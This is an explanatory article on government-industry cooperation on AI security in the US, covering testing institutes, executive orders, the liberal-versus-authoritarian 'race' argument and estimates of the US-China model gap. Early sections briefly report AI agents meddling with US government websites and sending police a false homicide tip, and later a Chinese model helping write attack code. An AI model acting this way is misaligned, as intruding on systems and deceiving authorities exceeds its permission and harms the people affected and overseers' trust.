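# Government-industry cooperation on AI security and its democratic trade-offs

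## What is government-industry cooperation on AI security?

Government-industry cooperation on AI security is joint work by governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. It ranges from officials and engineers exchanging warnings about hackers to the state owning the developer outright. Some cooperation has become hard to avoid because AI matters a great deal to national security, and private companies build and own most of it. Supporters argue that no company can defend itself against a foreign intelligence service alone. Critics fear that cooperation will give governments new powers or shelter the largest companies from competition, with little public visibility into either.

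### AI security and AI safety

AI security means protecting AI systems and the means of building them from theft, sabotage and misuse, and protecting others from attacks made with AI. Early work dealt mostly with tricks against narrow systems, such as altering a picture so that an image classifier misreads it, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The agenda's broader definition also includes guarding an AI company's core assets, testing whether a model makes cyberattacks easier, using AI to strengthen defences, and containing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with access to real software and infrastructure.

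AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from a model's own behaviour. An AI agent recently sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Security engineers work out what an adversary could reach, while safety engineers work out what the model might do wrong when nobody is attacking it.

The two fields overlap when a company's agents break into somebody else's computers. The owner of those computers has suffered an ordinary intrusion, and the developer has lost control of a model. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had disclosed that its agents had meddled with US government websites. The White House called notification and repair "a critical national security obligation". Arrangements that officials set up against foreign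 spies can therefore end up dealing with misbehaving software as well. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six American companies promised, among other things, internal controls to stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways.

### What the companies hold

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training means running vast amounts of data through a program and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement and retrain it to remove the developer's safeguards. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the research and development behind today's weights cost billions of dollars, and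 they consider weights priority targets for foreign intelligence services.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Theft of the weights is then no longer a problem, but misuse is harder to deal with because the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Open weights also matter politically because they let outside researchers examine a model directly and small companies build on it without asking a larger one for access.

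Distillation, a subtler way of copying, means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can open ordinary customer accounts, ask a model a great many questions and train its own system to imitate the answers. The rival gains part of the model's ability without access to its weights, so a developer could guard the weights perfectly and still lose some of their value through the product it sells.

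This capability is concentrated in a few companies largely because of money. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts AI with nuclear technology and the early internet. Government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, and the early internet grew out of research at a Pentagon agency, but private companies built most of modern AI. Private investment in AI in the United States was $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 12 times China's, and Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft alone were forecast to spend as much as $320 billion on AI development and infrastructure in 2025. According to the report, the United States hosts 74.4 percent of the world's compute, the processing power that AI needs, and private owners hold almost 94 percent of that American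 share.

AI expertise has followed the money into private companies. Egan and colleagues describe a federal government that has to manage the risks of a technology these companies understand far better than it does. The companies lack knowledge of national security and have little commercial reason to pay for protections that mainly benefit the country at large.

### The public bodies

Testing institutes measure what new models can do, ideally before their release. The US institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reports that the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.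 "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. CAISI receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

CAISI has so little money that it relies on industry even for its tests. Scale AI worked with it on a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be put to useful or harmful ends, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale's global head of policy presented the test as another tool for the government to assess risk. Governments commonly get measuring tools from private companies in technical regulation, but this limits how independent the measurement can be.

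Intelligence agencies know things about foreign attackers that no company does, and most of this knowledge is secret. Recently they have also begun to assess AI models. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump instructed several departments to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, has a leading role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that if a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks a participating developer for access to it for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports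 that in October Trump also put Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force".

Defence ministries are mainly customers, buying AI for their own work, and a large customer can influence a product through its purchasing terms. Police and prosecutors have a smaller role. For example, in November 2026 the US Justice Department set up a task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

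Legislatures and courts oversee the rest. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its test reports. Courts hear lawsuits such as the developer xAI's challenge to a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, in which the Justice Department intervened.

### Forms of cooperation, from loose to close

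Cooperation grows closer as each side's work comes to depend more on the other's decisions. Six forms cover most of the range.

1. Sharing threat information means that companies and agencies tell each other about attackers and software flaws and otherwise go their own ways. Under the June 2026 order the Treasury, with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, is to run a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it.
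2. In joint testing, a developer opens its models to government evaluators, often before the public can use them. CAISI reached agreements of this kind with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported.
3. Procurement turns the government into a paying customer with a contract to enforce. An analyst at the data company PitchBook told investors in autumn 2026 that $13.5 billion of US defence spending would go to autonomous systems and AI.
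4. Mandatory reporting or security rules replace the company's choice with a legal duty. Under President Biden, AI developers had to share safety test results with the federal government, a requirement that the Trump administration cancelled.
5. In a jointly funded project, both sides put resources into work that neither would do alone. NIST (2026), the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, has a partnership with the nonprofit MITRE to develop AI agents that detect attacks on power grids and water plants, though MITRE is not an AI company and NIST's announcement gives no split of the costs.
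6. State ownership puts the developer or its laboratory in the government's hands. Los Alamos is the standard precedent, and some proposals for a centralised project, a single government-led or government-backed effort to build the most advanced AI, would come near it.

Legal duties fit awkwardly into this list, since a company that must report is hardly cooperating by choice. They are included because voluntary arrangements tend to raise the question of what happens when a company stops cooperating. Egan and colleagues expect voluntary information-sharing to fall short as companies have more to lose from transparency, and they recommend that officials prepare a plan for compulsory sharing and testing in case it does. A strict reporting law can also give the government more control over a company than closer cooperation would, such as a joint research project in which the government may be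 the weaker partner.

### Two democratic worries

Cooperation could give the state too much power. A government that sees unreleased models and keeps what it learns secret gains an advantage over everyone outside the arrangement, including the legislators and judges who are supposed to supervise it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this framing pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

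Cooperation could also protect incumbents, the companies already established in a market. Large companies can afford to comply with security rules that would put a newcomer out of business, and they know the officials who write them. Selective access can have a similar effect. The June 2026 order lets the government choose "trusted partners" for early use of the most advanced models, which gives those companies a head start. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no public criteria exist for choosing them. Some expert advice also comes from people with a commercial interest. Several contributors to *AI Security Priorities* work for firms that sell AI testing or monitoring, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge the market for those services. RAND, a research organisation that employs other contributors, had the paper independently reviewed for that reason.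 The contributors' financial interest doesn't make their advice wrong, but readers should know about it.

Addressing one of these worries may make the other worse. Someone who mainly fears the companies will want a stronger state, with a well-funded testing institute and investigators who can compel answers. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which only a state with real powers can do. Someone who mainly fears the state will see such powers as a danger, and will want companies that can refuse a contract, publish what officials would rather keep quiet, or take the government to court. The first person will see that independence as a way for companies to escape accountability.

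Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices. Some critics feared that the executive would politicise CAISI's findings and soften them to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money. All of these could happen together. If companies need the government's contracts and the government needs their expertise, neither may have much reason to check the other, which should worry people on both sides.

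### US policy from 2023 to September 2026

Federal policy moved from voluntary promises to a reporting requirement and then back to voluntary promises. The Associated Press judges that the country is now further from governing AI than it was a few years ago. That is a fair assessment of developers' legal duties, but less so of government involvement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) finds that the June 2026 order, though voluntary in form, involves considerable institutional machinery, including the NSA's classified tests.

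- July 2023: leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safe, secure and transparent development.
- October 2023: Biden signed an executive order on AI risks to consumers, workers and national security.
- February 2024: NIST announced a consortium of companies, universities and other bodies to work with the new AI Safety Institute.
- January 2025: Trump repealed Biden's order on the first day of his second term.
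- June 2025: the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- July 2025: the White House published its AI Action Plan, which gave the private sector the leading role.
- December 2025: Trump signed an order aimed at blocking AI regulation by the states.
- May 2026: CAISI made its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, after Anthropic had withheld from the public a model with an extreme ability to find software flaws.
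- June 2026: Trump signed the order on classified testing and early government access.
- August 2026: the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework, as Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported, without releasing the text.
- September 2026: Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes.

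## Why is AI development described as a contest between liberal and authoritarian states?

Officials and AI executives often point to China to justify cooperation between government and companies. Their contest argument is that liberal states must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. A liberal state, in this sense, has an elected government that answers to courts as well as voters. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that AI had two possible futures and that there was "no third option". In one, the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits widely. In the other, authoritarian governments use AI to entrench and extend their power.

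The full argument has four premises and a conclusion. A "lead" here means the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability.

1. Advanced AI will give whoever leads in it decisive military or economic power.
2. Whoever leads will shape how the rest of the world uses AI.
3. Authoritarian leaders would use that position to repress their own people and coerce other countries.
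4. Companies in liberal states cannot hold the lead alone.
5. Therefore the governments of liberal states and their AI companies must cooperate.

In extracts that Lockwood quotes, Altman asked the US government and the private sector to develop security measures and build computing infrastructure together, and to settle how export controls would work. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reports that he also looked to international bodies as models, including the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

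People who argue that liberal states should stay ahead in AI want that lead for different reasons. Some want military superiority, and others want to prevent a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. A third group cares about whose technology the world buys, and a fourth wants enough of a lead to slow down and test AI systems. Many writers hold several of these views, but the views rest on different premises and sometimes lead to opposite policies.

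### Military advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a very strong military version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

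Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits the US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition defeated Iraq's army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would produce decades of progress in that time. He suggests that such a lead might even overcome nuclear weapons, since better sensors could find submarines, small drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop the remaining missiles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, although he accepts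 that deterrence may hold.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* agrees that such weapons would change war dramatically, but argues that powerful states would still face limits in turning military strength into the political results they want. Aschenbrenner's own example supports this. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, as it had set out to do, but Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years. A country could therefore win every battle against a less advanced rival and still be unable to decide how that rival governs itself.

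Some versions of the military argument are more modest. In another essay from 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, had proved that AI models were tools of "global and national strategic consequence". A model that can help attackers disrupt banks or power grids matters to national security, but this is far from showing that the country with the best model would win a war.

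The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, by Philip Zelikow and co-authors, calls for "democratic advantage" in frontier AI, with an emphasis on defense. They argue that the United States must find out what its most dangerous enemies could do with frontier AI and prepare to counter it. They expect the government to rely on private companies for much of this work. Their reasoning would hold even if China matched the United States in AI, since officials would still need access to the best models to understand the threat.

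### Preventing a lasting dictatorship

Dictators have always depended on others to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and police officers can warn the people they are supposed to arrest. Aschenbrenner fears that AI could remove this check on power. A single leader could control robotic soldiers and police that always obey, while other AI systems examined each citizen for signs of disloyalty. He writes that no past dictatorship was permanent, but that one with these tools might be.

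Amodei describes four ways AI could strengthen an autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance system that it has already used to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He also fears that a country that got ahead at the right moment might be very hard to catch, because each generation of AI can help design the next.

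In his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy (the "carrot"). *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* explains that he hoped to isolate the worst adversaries until they stopped competing, then use AI to help their citizens get around censorship.

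A democratic lead in AI may do little for people who already live under an autocracy. Amodei recognises that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own population. A police force can search citizens' messages without the world's best model, so a lead of a year or two would not stop it. This concern therefore supports keeping AI chips away from authoritarian governments more than it supports winning a race against them. Amodei wants to stop sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and he calls this perhaps the most important single action available.

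### Standards and exports

Altman's essay also said that leadership in AI involved "exporting the values that the technology upholds", and it proposed a fund to help countries that commit to democratic AI rules expand their computing capacity. In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins (2025), two former Biden administration officials, fear that if the United States lost its lead, China's security agencies could shape global AI standards to fit Chinese censorship rules. Such standards are the shared technical rules that let products from different makers work together. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* recommends that democracies pool their resources and supply the world with AI that helps individuals, such as tutors for students and encrypted communication for dissidents.

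The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, belongs partly in this group. It predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

These hopes depend on AI products carrying political values across borders. The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity* says advanced AI will probably reflect the values of its inventor, but adds that researchers do not know whether they can fix a system's values in advance. An undemocratic government can also use a system built in a democracy. Its interior ministry could, for example, use an American model to sort through private messages if the supplier allowed it or failed to notice.

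A lead in capability also does not guarantee a lead in sales. A school or hospital in a poorer country might reasonably choose a cheap Chinese open-weight model over a better but more expensive American one. The United States could then have the world's most capable AI but limited influence over how other countries use AI.

The export version can conflict with the other versions. If the aim is for the whole world to build on American technology, selling American chips to China looks like progress. Amodei compares this reasoning to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company made the casings. Buchanan and Collins report that the Trump administration decided in April 2025 to cut China off from newer AI chips, then reversed that decision in July after heavy lobbying by industry. Supporters and opponents of the reversal could both say that they wanted America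 to win.

### A lead to spend on safety

The most powerful AI systems may be dangerous even to the people who build them. A developer that is far ahead can delay a model while it looks for problems, but one with a close rival may feel that it can't. Aschenbrenner writes that a country with a "healthy lead" can "cash in" part of it if it needs more time for safety work. He suggests that a six-month delay might be necessary at a critical moment. A country with a two-year lead could manage that easily, but one with a two-month lead would probably race ahead.

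Amodei similarly argues that export controls denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise describes leadership in computing power as a safety strategy as well as an economic and security priority.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer in a liberal state is nine months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and plans to pause development for six months to test a new model. If the rival keeps working at the same speed and doesn't stop to test, the developer will finish testing three months ahead. But if spies steal the model's weights and the lead falls to one month, six months of testing would leave the developer five months behind. To avoid falling behind, it would have to cut testing to about one month.

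If spies steal a developer's model weights and nobody discovers the theft, the developer could spend six months on testing in the belief that it is still comfortably ahead. This is a strong reason to protect the weights. It also explains why someone who cares mainly about safety might welcome help from an intelligence agency, which may know about the spies before the company does.

If the foreign rival also agrees to test for six months, the developer keeps its one-month lead and both models are probably safer. An agreement that each side could verify would therefore give developers time to test, much as a long lead would. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it begins to move beyond human control. Aschenbrenner considers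 a safety treaty fanciful while the race is close, because either side could gain a permanent advantage by breaking it. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop without a means of enforcement.

Competition between domestic companies can also use up the lead. Even without any theft, a developer with an American rival one month behind is under almost the same pressure to cut its testing short, and protection against foreign spies will not relieve it. Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies within democracies, so that none of them can get ahead by being careless. If a government helped companies guard their weights but set no rules for testing, it might preserve the national lead, but the companies could still use it up competing with each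 other.

### Buchanan and Collins's bargain

Buchanan and Collins defend in detail the premise that companies cannot hold the lead alone. AI companies have plenty of private money, they argue, but further progress depends on things that only the government can provide or make easier to get. One is electricity. They cite Anthropic's estimate that the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, roughly as much as Argentina uses. Another is foreign talent. A Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021 found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers based in the United States came from abroad. A third is help against foreign spies.

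Under the proposed bargain, the government would make it easier to build power plants and transmission lines, admit more skilled immigrants, share intelligence about hackers and help companies vet foreign staff. In return, companies would pay for the new energy supply, explain their technology to officials and help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use it. Companies that work on national security would have to meet strict security standards. Both sides would put more time and money into testing new models with CAISI.

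Part of the military case is about how well armed forces use AI, rather than who invents it. Buchanan and Collins point out that France and Britain invented the tank during the First World War, but Germany was the first to master it and used it to defeat French and British forces in the Second. By the same reasoning, the United States could have the best AI companies in the world and gain little from them in a war if its armed forces had not learned to use their products.

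Some advocates of cooperation between government and AI companies prefer the model of the American railways in the 19th century. Private companies did most of the planning and building, while the government organised permits and set safety requirements for things like track widths and air brakes. Railways are a more reassuring precedent than the Manhattan Project because the government improved the industry without owning it. But AI companies might be helping intelligence agencies to analyse intercepted messages, which the railway companies did not do.

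Much of this bargain doesn't require a special relationship between officials and AI companies. A new transmission line can supply a car factory as well as a data centre, and a better visa system would help universities and hospitals. Congress could provide both through ordinary laws. The help against spies, the testing and the military work are different because they bring officials into the companies' operations, often in secret.

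The bargain also resembles the Chinese system it is supposed to compete with. Buchanan and Collins write that China has gained an edge by fusing its AI industry with its national security apparatus. Chinese companies supply technology that can support the military and domestic surveillance, and the state gives them protection and favourable policies in return. An American exchange of support for technology would look much the same without strict limits on how the government can use that technology. Buchanan and Collins do want such limits, and they praise an October 2024 memorandum in which President Biden set rules against using AI for human rights abuses and domestic surveillance. However, a later president can withdraw those rules. The article also discloses that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic, which would benefit from several of its proposals.

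### Does the conclusion follow?

Each version of the argument relies on different claims, so evidence against one version may leave another untouched.

| Version | What has to be true | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | A lead in AI decides conflicts, and an authoritarian leader would use one to coerce other countries | Control of global standards |
| Preventing a lasting dictatorship | AI lets rulers stop relying on human obedience, and other countries can keep the necessary technology from them | A decisive lead by one country |
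| Standards and exports | AI products carry political values, and foreign buyers choose products from democracies | Superintelligence or military dominance |
| A lead to spend on safety | Testing reduces the danger, and the leader uses its extra time for testing | A special threat from authoritarian governments |

The safety version of the argument does not by itself favour democracies, because a dictatorship with a nine-month lead would have just as much time to test its models. OpenAI argues that democracies are better placed to develop AI responsibly because they have transparency, independent oversight and the ability to correct mistakes through representative government. This is a good argument for democracy, but these strengths only help if the government uses them. For example, outsiders had little chance to spot mistakes in the White House's testing framework because it was unpublished.

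Whether China is close enough to threaten the American lead is an empirical question. The answer may also depend on what Americans do, since *Against Aschenbrenner* and other critiques argue that talk of a race makes one more likely. If all four premises are true, they support the view that some liberal state should lead in AI and that its companies will need help. It doesn't follow that the present US government should work with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google on whatever terms they agree between themselves. Similarly, someone can believe that an elected government should command the army and still object to a particular president, arms manufacturer or contract.

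A general argument for supporting democracies does not justify supporting a particular government without evidence of how that government behaves. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second most serious concern after the Chinese Communist Party, partly because the safeguards that stop governments from turning their armies and spies on their own citizens are eroding in some democracies. He would use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". *Current Affairs* accuses him of dividing the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to recent American military action abroad. Amodei's warnings about democratic governments answer part of that criticism, and they also mean that his argument supports cooperation only within firm limits.

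People in allied countries have a further reason for caution. Aschenbrenner writes of an alliance of democracies, but he insists that the United States must lead it. Voters in Canada or Japan might much prefer American leadership to Chinese leadership, but the lead would still belong to a foreign government whose president they cannot vote out of office.

A separate problem is that a company based in a democracy need not make its own decisions democratically. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. That standard is harsh, since hardly any business holds a vote before launching a product, but it is more reasonable when the product might give its owner the kind of power that the contest argument describes. Amodei includes AI companies in his list of dangers, and OpenAI says that democratic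 governments should decide on the rules and safeguards. Even if a government needs private expertise, it could buy from smaller companies, fund universities, work with developers in allied countries or build up its own laboratories. Supporters of cooperation with today's largest companies have to show why those alternatives would be worse.

The terms of cooperation also matter because people can fear authoritarian AI without wanting their own government and a few companies to hold most of the power. *All Watched Over* (2026) credits the success of the United States to its checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents, and warns that centralised means may not lead to a decentralised future. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made a related argument for spreading advanced AI widely, so that a handful of companies and governments cannot control the future. Meta has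 a commercial interest in that position, and wide access would also make misuse harder to prevent.

Some kinds of cooperation depend much less than others on the argument that AI development is a contest between liberal and authoritarian states. An official can warn a company that hackers are trying to steal its model weights without believing in superintelligence or the threat of a permanent dictatorship, and most people would want the company to be warned. An agreement that gives intelligence agencies secret access to unreleased models requires much more trust in the government. The public would have to believe that the agencies will use what they learn for defence, and that someone outside the agreement could find out if they didn't.

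## How well does the idea of a contest fit the evidence?

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were about seven months behind the best American ones, a gap small enough to make it reasonable to call the two countries competitors. But the contest argument also assumes that both countries want the same thing and that one would use AI far better than the other. The evidence supports those assumptions less well, and some researchers think acting on them could make AI more dangerous for everybody.

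### The size of the American lead

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. For the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

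CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading models. It used a method from school exams, treating models as students and test tasks as questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between its capability and the task's difficulty, and is even when the two are equal. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points roughly triple the odds of success, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

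On the tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 looks only about two months behind. But some of those tests are too easy to distinguish between good models. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on questions from a high-school maths contest, for example. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 only 44. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, but it fixed its set of tests in advance, and developers could not train their models on the unpublished questions. DeepSeek itself acknowledges a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

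The lag also depends on the skill. Overall, GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched one from only four months earlier at cyberattacks.

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it sound trivial. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance report finds* (2026) takes a figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3 percent and calls it the lowest on record. When both models get almost everything right, a small difference in scores can represent many months of work. Scores differ more on harder tests. In late November the ranking company Artificial Analysis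 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added.

Turning scores into months also takes some judgement, because companies release models weeks or months apart and a new Chinese model rarely has an American predecessor with exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that analysts can count from the American model just above it or the one just below, and that one choice overestimates the gap while the other underestimates it. He prefers to compare trend lines. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to Epoch AI's figure, because American companies often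 wait months to release their best models while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

The gap between American and Chinese models hardly matters for much everyday work. Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost $11.91 and a model from Alibaba cost $4.08. OpenAI's budget model was nearly as cheap as Alibaba's, at $4.35. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Such savings are a problem for the version of the contest argument that relies on selling American AI to the world.

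People who favour racing reply that a seven-month lead is alarmingly short. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Security officials have good reason to worry about the timing, because if an American model can break into well-defended computers today, a Chinese company may publish the weights of a similar model later in the year. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten CAISI exercises in writing attack code. Whichever country is ahead, banks and hospitals would need to use the months before such a release to repair their software.

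### How much China relies on American progress

Much of China's speed may come from following the United States. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past experience should put them roughly 13 months ahead, according to a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported in ChinaTalk. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk suggests that China gains even more from following, because Chinese companies can also learn from published research and stolen secrets, and buy specialised training data cheaply once it is a few months old.

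If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow China. If American companies held back every new model for six months of testing, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for something to copy, so the gap between them might barely change. According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more than a testing delay would, but probably not eliminate it.

Amodei reasons differently in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower development. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He would be right if those projects could maintain their pace without new American models to learn from. They might manage it, because the estimate of their dependence is based on little evidence and they could put more effort into their own research when copying became harder. They are also closest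 to the United States in writing software, the skill AI systems would need most to help build their successors.

Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres and American companies improve their defences against distillation. This supports the case for governments and companies protecting AI systems together more than the case for American companies simply going faster, since China would obtain part of any gains they made.

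In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that fear of losing makes people seize on Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it can't turn the surplus into AI without advanced chips. She also doubts that Chinese researchers are going home in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-born researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

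Someone worried about China could reasonably argue for a large margin of safety, because being wrong would be so harmful. But unless they say how large, no lead will ever be large enough to allow time for safety testing.

### What China is trying to achieve

Chinese government policy puts more weight on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's cabinet published in August 2025, aims for 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The government also wants a $100 billion AI industry by 2030 and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries, according to the RAND report *Full Stack* (Chan et al., 2025). DW reports that Chinese companies, short of the best chips, have concentrated on open models that are "good enough".

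Xi Jinping also wants influence abroad. He has offered to help developing countries develop AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). China is therefore competing quite openly over whose technology the world uses. This is much better evidence for a contest over standards and exports than for one in which the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything.

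Spending figures support the same conclusion. A national AI investment fund that China announced in January 2025 held about $8.2 billion, compared with the $320 billion that four American companies planned to spend that year. This comparison overstates the American lead, since Chinese companies and local governments also spend heavily. But 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A government convinced that superintelligence would be decisive this century would probably not leave its leading developers so short of money and chips.

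Chinese companies can be more ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said he wants to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. Supporters of the contest argument can also point out that the Chinese government may change its plans quickly and has plenty of control over the companies. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

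Chinese AI also has clear military uses. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts with the Chinese military from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms companies remained prominent, but private firms and universities also won contracts. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

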